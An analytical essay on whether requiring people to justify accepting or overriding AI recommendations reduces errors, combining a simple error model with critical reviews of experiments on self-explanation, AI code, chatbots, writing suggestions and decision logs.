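Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, and a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong. If a reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones, useful overrides make up *h* × *e* of all cases and needless overrides make up *f* × (1 − *e*).

The organisation now asks for a reason for each override. To avoid the bother, the reviewer makes fewer of them, and both kinds fall by the same share *c*. Every needless override that disappears removes an error, while every useful one that disappears adds an error. The share of cases that end in an error therefore falls by:

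*c*[*f*(1 − *e*) − *he*]

If this number is negative, errors rise.

If an adviser is wrong 10% of the time and a requirement cuts overrides by 40%, then *e* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4. A weak reviewer who overrides half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones (*h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1) makes 5 useful overrides and 9 needless ones in 100 cases. The requirement prevents 3.6 errors and causes 2, so there are 1.6 fewer errors overall. A strong reviewer who overrides 80% of the wrong recommendations and only 3% of the right ones (*h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.03) makes 8 useful overrides and 2.7 needless ones, so the same requirement adds about 2.1 errors.

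The requirement helps when most overrides are mistakes. An organisation could check this before adding a reason box by looking at how a sample of past overrides turned out. The size of *c* affects only how much the requirement helps or harms.

If a reason box deters good and bad overrides in the same proportion, then whenever it helps, a complete ban on overrides would help more. For the weak reviewer, a ban would prevent 4 errors per 100 cases, while the box prevents 1.6. The box also lowers the reviewer's discernment, *h* − *f*, from 40 percentage points to 24, even as errors fall. The case for asking for reasons instead of banning overrides therefore depends on deterring bad overrides more than good ones.

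If needless overrides fall by a share *b* and useful ones by a share *g*, errors fall by *bf*(1 − *e*) − *ghe*. The table shows a hypothetical case in which needless overrides fall by 60% and useful ones by 10%.

| Errors per 100 cases | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 14.0 | 4.7 |
| All overrides fall by 40% | 12.4 | 6.8 |
| Needless overrides fall by 60%, useful ones by 10% | 9.1 | 3.9 |
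| No overrides allowed | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With this selective effect, the requirement helps both reviewers and does better than a ban. But the strong reviewer's useful overrides outnumber the needless ones by about three to one, so the requirement has to deter the needless ones about three times as strongly as the useful ones just to break even.

Having to give a reason plausibly deters harmful changes more than useful ones, because a planner who knows about a promotion can cite it, while one who is only fiddling with the number has nothing to write. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, cites Goodwin's experiment as evidence that documenting reasons can reduce gratuitous changes. But the experiment doesn't establish that harmful changes were deterred more. If most of the participants' changes were harmful, deterring harmful and useful changes equally would also have improved their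 accuracy.

The field evidence suggests that requiring a justification might deter minor changes more than damaging ones. Changes made without a reason are mostly small, and they waste time but do little damage. The damaging changes are often upward adjustments made in the hope that a promotion will sell more than it does, and the people making them can already give that reason. Someone who correctly senses that something is off but can't say what would have more trouble writing a required justification than someone who is too optimistic about a promotion.

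The calculation also treats all errors alike. If wrongly accepting advice is twice as bad as wrongly overriding it, the weak reviewer's 5 useful overrides count as much as 10 needless ones, and the equal 40% cut becomes slightly harmful. But only overrides that improve the result should count as useful, and the upward adjustments in the wrong direction didn't improve it. This makes the requirement look better for forecasting than for yes-or-no decisions.

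Finally, whether the requirement helps can change even if the reviewers stay the same. If it deters good and bad overrides equally, it does more harm than good once the share of wrong advice exceeds *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is about 17% for the weak reviewer and under 4% for the strong one. *Graphical adjustment of statistical forecasts* (1989), a small experiment with twelve people, found a corresponding pattern in forecasting, where adjustments improved poorer forecasts but made little difference to those that were already nearly as good as possible. A company might therefore add a reason box while its formula works well, and then the market might change and make the formula worse. Its planners' overrides would then be more valuable, but the box would still discourage them.

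## Explaining AI output in one's own words and questioning its assumptions

Goodwin's forecasters may have made better decisions only because changing a forecast took more effort. Designers of reason boxes usually hope that writing a reason will also help people understand the case better. That hope rests mainly on research on self-explanation, mostly with students learning from correct textbook material. A few experiments have since tried similar exercises with AI output.

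### Students who explain as they study

In *Self explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) studied how college students learn mechanics from worked examples, which are problems with full solutions. The students read the textbook, studied the examples while talking aloud, and then solved problems alone without feedback. The researchers analysed recordings of eight students and compared those who later solved the problems well with those who did not.

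The successful students explained much more of each example to themselves. When a solution gave no reason for a step, such as splitting a block's weight into two forces, they worked out when the step applies and connected it to a principle in the text. They were also better at noticing when they didn't understand something. The less successful students explained little, misjudged how much they understood, and later relied heavily on the examples. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up report, argues that explaining an example produces new general knowledge, which fills gaps in what students learned from the text.

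A comparison of eight students can't show that explaining caused the difference, since stronger students may explain more. Later researchers dealt with this by prompting only some students to explain. A meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 results from 64 research reports. Prompted students scored on average 0.55 standard deviations higher than unprompted students. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical prompted student did better than about 71% of unprompted students.

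The benefit seems to depend on what the prompt asks for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks down the results of the meta-analysis by type of prompt. Prompts to justify something, the type closest to a reason box, had an average effect of 0.42 across 20 results. Prompts to explain had an average effect of 0.68 across 12 results. Multiple-choice prompts averaged only 0.24, but that figure comes from just two results and could be due to chance. Asking students about their own understanding also did little. The British Psychological Society finds this logical in its research digest, because such a question doesn't make students connect the ideas they are learning. These figures come from different experiments with different students and subjects, so they are weak evidence that one wording is better than another.

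The average also includes experiments in which prompts made no difference or even harmed learning. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests taken immediately afterwards, but less convincing evidence of a reliable benefit in classrooms.

The larger problem for anyone designing a reason box is that these students were usually explaining correct material, and the researchers measured what they learned. A person reviewing AI advice, however, has to notice when it is wrong. If explaining a correct solution makes it easier to remember and believe, explaining an incorrect one might have the same effect.

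### Questions about AI-written code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven ways of making student programmers think about code written by a language model. They worried that students who copy such code wrongly believe they are learning.

One technique, Explain-before-Usage, comes directly from the research on self-explanation. The student sees the code immediately but can't yet use it. A language model highlights an important part of the code and generates a short question about it. The student types an answer, and the model scores it from 0 to 5 for accuracy and completeness and gives feedback. The student has three attempts, after which the correct answer appears. After three to five questions, the student can use the code.

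This is stricter than a box that accepts any text, because the system checks the answer and responds immediately. But a student can still use the code without understanding it by typing nonsense, though this is tedious and takes nine to fifteen bad answers. The questions are also about what the code does, not why the student is willing to use it.

The technique depends on the model's ability to judge explanations, which is not guaranteed. In *ExplainRoute*, Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) had a language model classify learners' explanations of lines of code as incorrect, partial, adequate or uncertain. On 443 explanations, its classifications agreed poorly with labels derived from experts' scores, scoring 0.24 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The study used a different model for a somewhat different task, but a workplace that wanted software to reject rote justifications would need to run a similar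 check first.

In the other six techniques, students did one of the following:

- typed over the code line by line
- put scrambled lines in order
- found errors that the model had deliberately inserted
- turned a plain-language outline into code
- stepped through the program and predicted the values of its variables (Trace-and-Predict)
- answered questions about what each step should do before seeing the line that did it (Lead-and-Reveal)

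The first experiment divided 82 students from a data structures course among the seven techniques and a comparison group, which received the code and an explanation but was not asked to do anything with them. All the students worked on four tasks with AI and then wrote two similar programs without it. On these programs, the comparison group scored 31.5 out of 100, the Lead-and-Reveal group scored 58.3, and the groups that reordered lines or predicted values each scored about 54. Explain-before-Usage was not among the best three.

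These differences are large, but none was statistically significant, because each group had only ten or eleven students and scores varied widely within groups. Kazemitabaar and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 153 students for a good chance of detecting differences of this size. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether answering questions about code helps.

Some students found that Explain-before-Usage helped them understand each important step. Others complained that it asked about lines whose purpose was obvious, or that it taught them "little bits" of the code without the overall design. A reason box could have a similar problem, since an officer could sensibly explain each number in a loan application without asking whether the applicant should get the loan.

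In the second experiment, 42 students used plain AI code and revised versions of two techniques. Lead-and-Reveal now required typed answers instead of multiple choice, and Trace-and-Predict added the explanation questions from Explain-before-Usage.

| | Plain AI code | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on later tasks without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
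| Time spent with the code | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Reported workload | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and later score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The scores again didn't differ significantly, but the version with explanation questions took more than twice as long as plain code and felt like more work. Kazemitabaar and colleagues emphasise that students' confidence in their ability to write similar code significantly predicted how well they did only with Lead-and-Reveal.

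That result is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.26 is low, and the paper reports no test of whether it differs from 0.16. The significance level also matches a calculation based on 84 results, which suggests the analysis treated each student's two scores as if they came from different people.

In both experiments, the researchers assumed the AI's final code was correct, so they did not test whether any technique helps people reject bad code. The technique with deliberately inserted errors came closest to testing this, but students knew the errors were there. Many found the mixture of right and wrong code confusing, and they reported much more frustration than students with plain code.

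### Explaining an answer back to the assistant

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested a simpler version of self-explanation. After answering a question, the study's chatbot asked users to explain in their own words what they had understood. It then gave feedback, corrected misunderstandings and decided whether to ask again.

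The 85 participants, mostly university students, each used an ordinary chatbot, the explain-back version, a version that presented counterarguments, or a version that gave hints instead of complete answers. One task was to learn an academic concept, and the other was to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. Participants rated how well they understood the material and then answered a question, which a researcher graded.

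On the concept task, the explain-back group scored 2.36 out of 3 and the ordinary chatbot group scored 1.90. But the explain-back group rated its understanding slightly lower, at 4.32 out of 5 compared with 4.65. Converted roughly to a scale from 0 to 100, the explain-back group rated itself at 83 and scored 79, while the chatbot group rated itself at 91 and scored 63. This pattern is what one would expect if explaining exposes what people don't know, though the exact gaps mean little because self-ratings and grades measure different things. One participant described having to check their understanding and scrolling up to see the answer.

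The higher score could still be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.073), as did the explain-back group's advantage on the puzzle (p = 0.097). The only clear improvement over the ordinary chatbot group was the hint group's score on the puzzle.

The groups also differed in other ways. The ordinary chatbot gave one long, complete answer, while the alternatives kept most replies to a paragraph or two and also offered summaries and quizzes. Any of these features might have helped. Participants in the explain-back group gave only about one explanation per task, and some didn't realise the request was meant for them.

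The evidence on effort is confusing. The paper's abstract says explaining back increased mental workload, but the statistical test found no difference in workload among the four groups. The paper says the explain-back group finished the concept task faster than the chatbot group, but the sign of the test statistic suggests the explain-back group was slower, if the sign has the same meaning as in the paper's other comparisons.

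As in the coding experiments, nobody planted wrong answers to see whether users would catch them. People who discover how little they understand might check an AI system's answer more carefully, but they might also defer to it, since they have less reason to trust their own objections.

### When giving reasons raises confidence

Older research in psychology raises a more direct concern, that explaining a claim can make people believe it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people considered something more likely after explaining why it might be true or imagining it happening. For example, people who imagined a particular candidate winning an election thought that candidate more likely to win.

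Koehler argues that to explain a claim, people have to treat it as true for a while. This assumption shapes how they see the problem, and they interpret the evidence in ways that fit the claim and look for information that bears on it. They pay less attention to alternatives and become more confident in the claim, and the added confidence remains after the exercise ends.

Suppose an AI system recommends declining a loan application, and a loan officer with no opinion yet must fill in a box labelled "Why is this recommendation right?" The officer looks for facts that support declining, such as a missed payment two years ago, and finds some because nearly every file contains something unfavourable. The officer may end up more convinced than before. If the recommendation was wrong, filling in the box has increased overreliance while producing a thoughtful written reason.

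Explaining can also lead people to overlook exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, ran two experiments in which people learned to sort items into categories. Explaining why an item belonged to its category encouraged people to look for a broad pattern. When the pattern had exceptions, explaining made the categories harder to learn. The researchers attribute the benefits of explanation to the same search for patterns, which helps when the pattern has no exceptions.

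An AI system that is usually right may be wrong mainly about unusual cases. Suppose it recommends lending to an applicant with a steady income and little debt. A loan officer could accept the recommendation and write that the applicant fits the pattern of a good borrower. Writing that reason might make the officer less attentive to a note in the file that the applicant's contract ends next month. Nobody has shown that this happens with AI advice, but it would be a serious weakness in a requirement meant to catch rare errors.

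The usual remedy is to ask people for reasons against their own view. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their chosen answer was to be right. People tend to be overconfident on such questions. A well-calibrated person would be right about 70% of the time when they give their answer a 70% chance.

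In one experiment, some participants listed reasons for and against both possible answers before choosing. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In another, participants chose an answer first and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only writing contradicting reasons improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people had already thought of one when they chose.

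Giving a supporting reason did not make these people more confident, which may seem to conflict with Koehler's review. Both findings could hold if explaining a claim gives people with no opinion new arguments for it, while people who have already chosen only repeat old ones. If so, asking people to justify accepting AI advice could push the undecided towards it and have no effect on those who have already decided to accept it, without helping either group catch mistakes.

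Asking for the best reason the recommendation might be wrong looks more promising, but the 1980 experiments don't show that it would improve decisions about advice, because they were about people's confidence in their own answers to trivia questions. People who must invent an objection to every recommendation may also become warier of all of them, including the right ones. And if the system is right 95% of the time, most of the objections will be to good advice, so people may soon settle on a stock phrase such as "data may be out of date".

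### Questions about a plan's assumptions

Ghosh and colleagues tried a milder way of encouraging doubt, asking people to consider the assumptions behind an AI system's plan or what would happen if part of the plan failed. Unlike the coding and chatbot experiments, theirs included planted errors, which let them measure overreliance.

For each of five writing tasks, the 214 participants reviewed an AI-generated plan and a finished draft that followed it. They rated how ready the output was to use, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. Three of the five plans contained an error. In one of these, participants needed a report on user reviews of a productivity app, many of them complaints about unreliable features. The plan included a step to emphasise the positive comments, so the draft described users as largely happy. The researchers counted participants as overreliant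 if they accepted a flawed draft in their feedback.

Participants in the assumptions group mostly selected their answers from a short list written by a language model. They clicked on a step in the plan and ticked the assumptions behind it. The list included a distractor, and participants could also type their own assumption. For example, one step in a plan for a library notice was to open with an engaging sentence, and a possible assumption was that members are more likely to read a notice that begins with a clear, appealing summary. Participants had to identify assumptions for at least one step and on average did so for several, which suggests that they weren't just trying to get past the screen.

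Participants in the what-if group selected the step they considered most critical and then had to write a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed, though they could answer "No impact". A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed. Unlike the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, none of the groups had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting the draft.

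Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. This difference was small, and it was the only significant difference in overreliance between any two groups. Overreliance in the assumptions group was not significantly lower than in the control group, so the study does not establish the abstract's claim that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The assumptions group also had the lowest underreliance, though not significantly, so there is no sign that the questions made people distrust the AI's recommendations in general.

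The paper's appendix appears to contradict even the ranking of the groups. It reports a statistical model of how often people judged the output correctly, adjusted for differences between participants and tasks.

| | Accuracy given in the appendix | Accuracy if the model counted mistakes as correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions questions | 33% | 67% |
| Both sets of questions | 42% | 58% |
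| No questions | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 58% | 42% |

The main text ranks the groups in the opposite order from the appendix, with the assumptions group the most accurate. The most likely explanation is that the model counted mistakes as correct answers. Reversing the appendix's percentages restores the order in the main text. This error would also explain why participants did better on flawed drafts than on sound ones in the appendix, but worse in the main text.

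If that is what happened, the questions about assumptions may have raised accuracy from 48% to 67%, which would be a useful improvement. But the appendix gives two p-values for this comparison: 0.002, which would be strong evidence of an effect, and 0.33, which would be almost none.

Uneven dropout may also have skewed the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size. The control group ended with 60 people and the assumptions group with 45, which implies that about a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. If the less patient people left, those who remained might have caught more errors than the control group even without being asked any questions.

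The assumptions group had a menu that put possible assumptions into words for them, step by step, while the what-if group had to think of consequences unaided. Because the groups differed in the subject of the questions and the amount of help as well as the form of the answers, the comparison doesn't show that selecting an answer works better than writing one.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how either type of question might help. Several had looked mainly at the draft and paid little attention to the plan until the questions prompted them to return to it, and often to the source material as well. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, then went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have. If asked only for a reason, the same person could have answered that the draft "reads well" without going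 back to the plan.

The questions took participants little effort. Reported mental load for the tasks as a whole didn't differ among the four groups. Participants rated the assumptions questions as significantly less demanding than the two sets together.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which questions reduced overreliance. They rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either set alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with answering one set or none. The abstract reports a different mismatch, that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but that difference was not significant either. In interviews, six participants preferred the assumptions questions and four preferred the what-if questions. A company that chose its prompts by user ratings would probably show both sets, and its staff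 would do more work without being shown to catch more errors.

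## Students who write a reason for each AI writing suggestion

Tao and colleagues tested requiring students to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected an AI writing suggestion. None of the exercises with code, chatbots or plans required this. Of all the experiments with AI, theirs is the most similar to the loan officer's reason box. Its main result is encouraging, but many of the reasons students wrote were poor.

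### The eight suggestions

The experiment took place during a class in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching and explained how educational data could test their position. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then produced eight suggestions for revising each draft. Tao and colleagues designed the set so that four parts of the proposal each received one sound suggestion and one flawed one.

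| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Accurate, relevant theory to support the hypothesis | A made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | Useful details about how to collect the data | A data source irrelevant to the proposal |
| Analysis | A feasible improvement to the method | A logically incorrect interpretation of possible results |
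| Writing | A fix for a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | A structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background section |

A language model wrote new suggestions for each student, so some might not have been sound or flawed as intended. The first author checked 152 of them. All those meant to be flawed had the intended flaw, and five of the 76 meant to be sound had problems, mostly a slightly overstated claim.

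Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. Instructors presented the activity as preparation for a class discussion and did not tell students to look for errors. Students were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 64 accepted or rejected each suggestion and wrote a brief reason each time, while the other group of 65 made the same decisions without writing anything.

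A third group, of 62 students, could accept all, some or none of the suggestions, much as commercial writing assistants allow. A configuration error prevented the students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so Tao and colleagues used only this group's initial choice.

### Fewer flawed suggestions accepted, and no fewer sound ones

Students who had to write reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and slightly more sound ones.

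| | Only chose (65 students) | Chose and wrote reasons (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discernment | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

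Students' discernment nearly tripled when they wrote a reason for each decision. They correctly accepted a sound suggestion or rejected a flawed one about 58% of the time without writing reasons and about 73% of the time when they wrote them. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could easily be due to chance.

Tao and colleagues also report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of acceptance are the share accepted divided by the share rejected. For flawed suggestions, the odds were 65 to 35 (about 1.9) without reasons and 41 to 59 (about 0.7) with them, an odds ratio of 0.37. The paper gives 0.27 because its statistical model compares students with the same general inclination to accept, which usually produces a ratio further from 1. The paper describes this as 73% lower odds, but students accepted only a little over a third fewer flawed suggestions.

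For sound suggestions, the model's odds ratio was 1.49. Dividing the odds ratio for flawed suggestions, 0.27, by 1.49 gives 0.18. This ratio is the most important result in the analysis because it compares the effect of writing reasons on flawed and sound suggestions. It would have been close to 1 if students had just become warier of everything. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

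The evidence on students who accepted everything is weaker. Writing reasons roughly halved their share, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). A student who accepts everything has a discernment of zero, so having fewer such students raises a group's average. The averages imply that the other students also did better when they wrote reasons. Among students who did not accept everything, those who chose without writing reasons accepted roughly 73% of sound suggestions and 49% of flawed ones, while those who wrote reasons accepted roughly 83% and 30%. This comparison is only rough because the groups are no longer randomly assigned once some students are left out.

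Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, most clearly for the made-up theory. This matters because accepting fictitious references is harder to defend than accepting the writing suggestion, whose flaw is debatable. Plenty of good academic writing puts the background before the hypothesis, so a student who accepted that structure may not have made much of a mistake.

Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a current AI system would normally produce. If 95% were sound, the break-even formula given earlier shows that a fall of only 1.3 points in acceptance of sound suggestions would cancel out a 24-point fall in acceptance of flawed ones. The experiment can't rule out a loss that large, because its confidence interval includes a fall of about four points for a typical student. If 80% were sound, it would take a six-point loss to cancel out the benefit,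 so the requirement would probably still help. Both calculations assume that students would remain as good at spotting flaws when flaws were rarer, which is doubtful.

Tao and colleagues did not assess whether the revised proposals were better, though students whose drafts had fewer fictitious references presumably benefited.

### What the students wrote

The 64 students wrote 512 reasons. Tao and colleagues analysed the 256 that concerned flawed suggestions, because whether a sound suggestion is helpful depends partly on what the writer wants. The first author, who knew what was wrong with each suggestion, did most of the coding, and the other two questioned the interpretations. Another reader might have sorted some of the reasons differently.

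When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave vague approval, such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable", which would fit almost any suggestion. Others relied on a rule of thumb. One accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice", and others assumed that another data source would make any study more credible. Those rules are often right, but students can't use them to tell a relevant source from an irrelevant one.

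Some students repeated the AI's argument. Students who accepted the flawed suggestion about structure wrote that it would improve flow and readability, which was the reason included with the suggestion and which they could have written without looking back at the draft.

Students often gave better reasons for rejecting suggestions, but this depended on the flaw. Most who rejected the incorrect interpretation of results identified the error in its logic, which they could find just by reading the suggestion carefully. Many who rejected the irrelevant data source or the unsuitable structure also identified the problem, but many others just called the change unnecessary. Some of them explained why. One student thought a national dataset might make the study more general but was too much for a short proposal. Others wrote only "I don't need it".

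A few students wrote "Not really necessary" for all four flawed suggestions. The reason looks rote, but all four decisions were right. A supervisor who judged these students by their reasons would have marked them down for correct decisions. Hospitals have a similar problem with the empty reasons clinicians enter to get past medication alerts.

The gap between students' decisions and their reasons was widest for the made-up theory. Judging from the counts, about 39 of the 64 students rejected it. Twenty-four said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned a factual error. One of these students had tried to verify the theory and thought the journal's name sounded invented. Others noticed a conflict with what they knew about learning, and some just doubted the claim and wanted to read more before accepting it.

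One student who rejected the theory asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" Someone who reasons this way would also reject a genuine study that contradicted their hypothesis, and might well accept an invented one that supported it. Tao and colleagues interpret the student's question as a misunderstanding of academic writing, since a good argument addresses evidence against it. The student's reasoning also makes the main result less certain, because students might have accepted more of the language model's invented theories if those theories had supported their hypotheses.

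The students who caught the fabrication often already knew something about theories of learning. Writing a reason prompts people to use what they know but doesn't teach them anything new. Tao and colleagues therefore worry that the requirement might mostly help students who are already well prepared and widen the gap between them and the rest. They couldn't test this because the survey was anonymous and didn't measure what students knew beforehand.

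### Whether writing the reason is what helped

Tao and colleagues conclude that the "effective ingredient" is having to articulate one's reasoning, and that extra clicks alone do not help. They base the claim about clicks on the third group. About 32% of those students chose to accept everything, and 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately still accepted all eight. But because of the configuration error, this is the only result on which the third group can be compared with the others. Deciding separately might have helped the remaining students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, but the experiment could not have detected this.

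A larger problem for the claim about articulation, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, is that students who wrote reasons also spent more time on the task. Among those who did not accept everything, the median time rose from two minutes to five. Much of the increase was presumably typing, but students also keep looking at a suggestion while they type about it. A compulsory pause might have had some of the same effect.

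However, time alone can't explain how selective students were. Those who wrote reasons and still accepted every suggestion took about as long as the more selective students who wrote nothing, but spent the time writing weak reasons.

Asking for a reason may also hint that some of the suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicious students would have rejected more sound suggestions too, and these students didn't. That is a good argument against general suspicion, but a hint could also prompt students to check the suggestions, rejecting the flawed ones and keeping the sound ones. In Bo and colleagues' logic problems, a warning to verify the advice helped people decide when to rely on it, and a reason box may work partly as a warning that people can't skip.

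The students' written reasons give mixed support to the articulation theory. If putting a judgement into words is what exposes a flaw, most students who rejected the made-up theory should have written that it was made up or that they doubted it, but most did not. They may have thought more than they wrote. Expecting to write a reason may also have made them read more carefully, with the writing itself adding little. Students in the other group wrote no reasons, so there is no way to compare the two groups' thinking.

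Accountability is a less likely explanation. The survey was anonymous and the activity ungraded, so nobody could hold a student to a particular answer. Students who wrote reasons later discussed the exercise with classmates, but so did those who wrote none.

Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that writes something equally long but without judging the suggestion. These students might summarise each suggestion before deciding on it. Another group could read a warning that several suggestions contain errors. If students who wrote reasons still did best, there would be much stronger evidence that articulating reasons helps. This matters in practice because a warning or a short pause takes users much less effort than writing eight reasons.

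The test also took place in a single sitting in one course. Tao and colleagues note that students may take more care when a grade is at stake, so the experiment could understate what the requirement achieves in assessed work. It could also overstate the effect, because the students wrote only eight reasons each, while the requirement was new to them. Even so, about one in six accepted every suggestion, typically with short reasons that they sometimes reused.

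### Decision logs in university courses

Some university teachers already ask for reasons throughout a course. Elkhodr and Gide (2026), in *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy*, recommend the decision log mentioned earlier, with reasons of 50 to 75 words. They would give 70% of the marks for the documented process and 30% for the finished product, and would require every student to reject some of the AI's suggestions.

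The rejection quota would stop students from accepting every suggestion, and it signals that they should expect errors. But the number of required rejections stays the same however many errors there are. A student who receives ten good suggestions and must reject two has to make two bad decisions and invent reasons for them. Experienced students could also ask the AI for a few obviously poor suggestions to reject. The quota would suit an exercise with planted flaws, such as the one Tao and colleagues designed, much better than ordinary coursework.

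In *Embedding assurance within learning*, the same researchers examined what students put in such logs (Elkhodr and Gide, 2026). They audited 25 reports by groups of four students in two cybersecurity courses at Central Queensland University in Australia. Each group asked an AI system to assess the security risks facing a fictional healthcare organisation. For each of 12 to 15 assets, such as a patient database, the group recorded the AI's risk rating beside its own, said whether it accepted, modified or rejected the AI's assessment, and explained why. Groups also had to include their complete exchanges with the AI in an appendix.

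The auditor could check the groups' reasons against that appendix. One group wrote that the AI had underestimated a risk, but the appendix contained no AI rating for that asset. Another group attributed to the AI a position on a type of asset that never appeared in the recorded output. None of the 25 reports allowed the auditor to trace every claim about the AI to something it had produced. Elkhodr and Gide called only three of them substantially auditable.

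Many of the reasons were formulaic. Groups wrote that "AI did not fully account for regulatory requirements" without naming a requirement or saying what they had changed. Elkhodr and Gide think some students may have had an AI system write or polish these entries, but acknowledge that the documents can't prove it. The students might instead have been short of time or known too little about cybersecurity to be more specific. Missing records don't prove dishonesty either, since a group can have a real exchange with an AI system and forget to save it.

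The same person designed the assignment, taught both courses, led the development of the log and audited the reports. No independent marker repeated the checks. This could have biased the results in either direction, though someone with a stake in the method had little obvious reason to make it look bad. The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show whether keeping a log improved students' decisions about the AI's advice, only that the logs were poor evidence of how students had made those decisions.

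Checking the logs roughly doubled the marking time and exposed an incentive to invent accounts. Groups that documented everything honestly produced long appendices that were tedious to write and hard to mark, while a group could invent a tidy account with less work. Weighting the documented process at 70% would increase the reward for a convincing account, whether or not it was honest.

*From tool to scaffold* (Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from an 11-week programme for Saudi university students learning academic writing in English. With each major assignment, students kept a log of their prompts, the AI's output, what they accepted or rejected, and why. The 31 students in this class improved from 11.2 to 15.2 out of 20 on a timed essay, while the 22 in an ordinary class improved from 11.2 to 11.9. Students also rated their own critical thinking with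 digital tools on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 100. The programme class rose from 57 to 90, and the ordinary class stayed at 56.

Besides keeping the log, students in the programme learned to write prompts, compare outlines, verify claims and decide how much to rely on AI, so the log's own contribution is unknown. The researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students. They warn that the novelty of the tools and the extra structured work may have inflated the gains. The questionnaire also covered the same habits the programme had taught.

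The questionnaire figures for the ordinary class are also hard to believe. The average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the totals were whole numbers, as they should be for this type of questionnaire, these figures are possible only if 21 of the 22 students had the same total both times and the other student's total rose by one point. When people answer 20 questions twice, more than two months apart, their totals almost never match this closely. An error in the data or its reporting seems more likely, and until someone explains it, the study provides little support for decision logs.

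### Having a chatbot write the reason

People who must give a reason for accepting an AI's suggestion can ask the same AI to write that reason. The written reason is then the AI's assessment of its own advice, and the person may not have judged the advice at all. It is unknown how often people do this when they must justify accepting or overriding AI advice, but researchers have studied similar kinds of writing.

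Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, followed 283 Estonian students through 13 weekly assignments. Each week, students wrote a short reflective essay, asked a chatbot for feedback on it and wrote a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful. The course encouraged students to write the essays themselves but did not forbid AI. AI-detection software classified 8.5% of the essays as probably AI-generated in the first assignment and 40.3% in the last.

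The detector does not officially support Estonian. In a test by Karjus and colleagues, it correctly classified all 25 human texts and all 25 AI-written texts, but missed nearly all of another 25 that AI had lightly edited. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though an error rate that stayed the same all semester would not explain a nearly fivefold rise. Most students received full marks for meeting the basic requirements, so they had little reason to put in more effort. Karjus and colleagues warn that students can also generate "prescribed rationales", the reasons a teacher requires for accepting or rejecting feedback.

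The researchers ran the detector on the essays, not on the students' short comments about feedback, which are closer to a justification requirement. Over the semester, the share of comments that described the feedback as giving usable suggestions fell from 67% to 43%, and more students complained that it was generic or had misread their essay. Students may have become better judges of feedback or grown tired of the course. Either way, repeated short evaluations don't inevitably become more approving.

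Suspected AI use in surveys can vary widely with the setting. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people to answer questions about drones and privacy, some of them in their own words. The researchers recorded copying, pasting and typing, and asked at the end whether participants had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment service popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Individual choices may not fully explain the gap, since about 40% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses and may have been working together.

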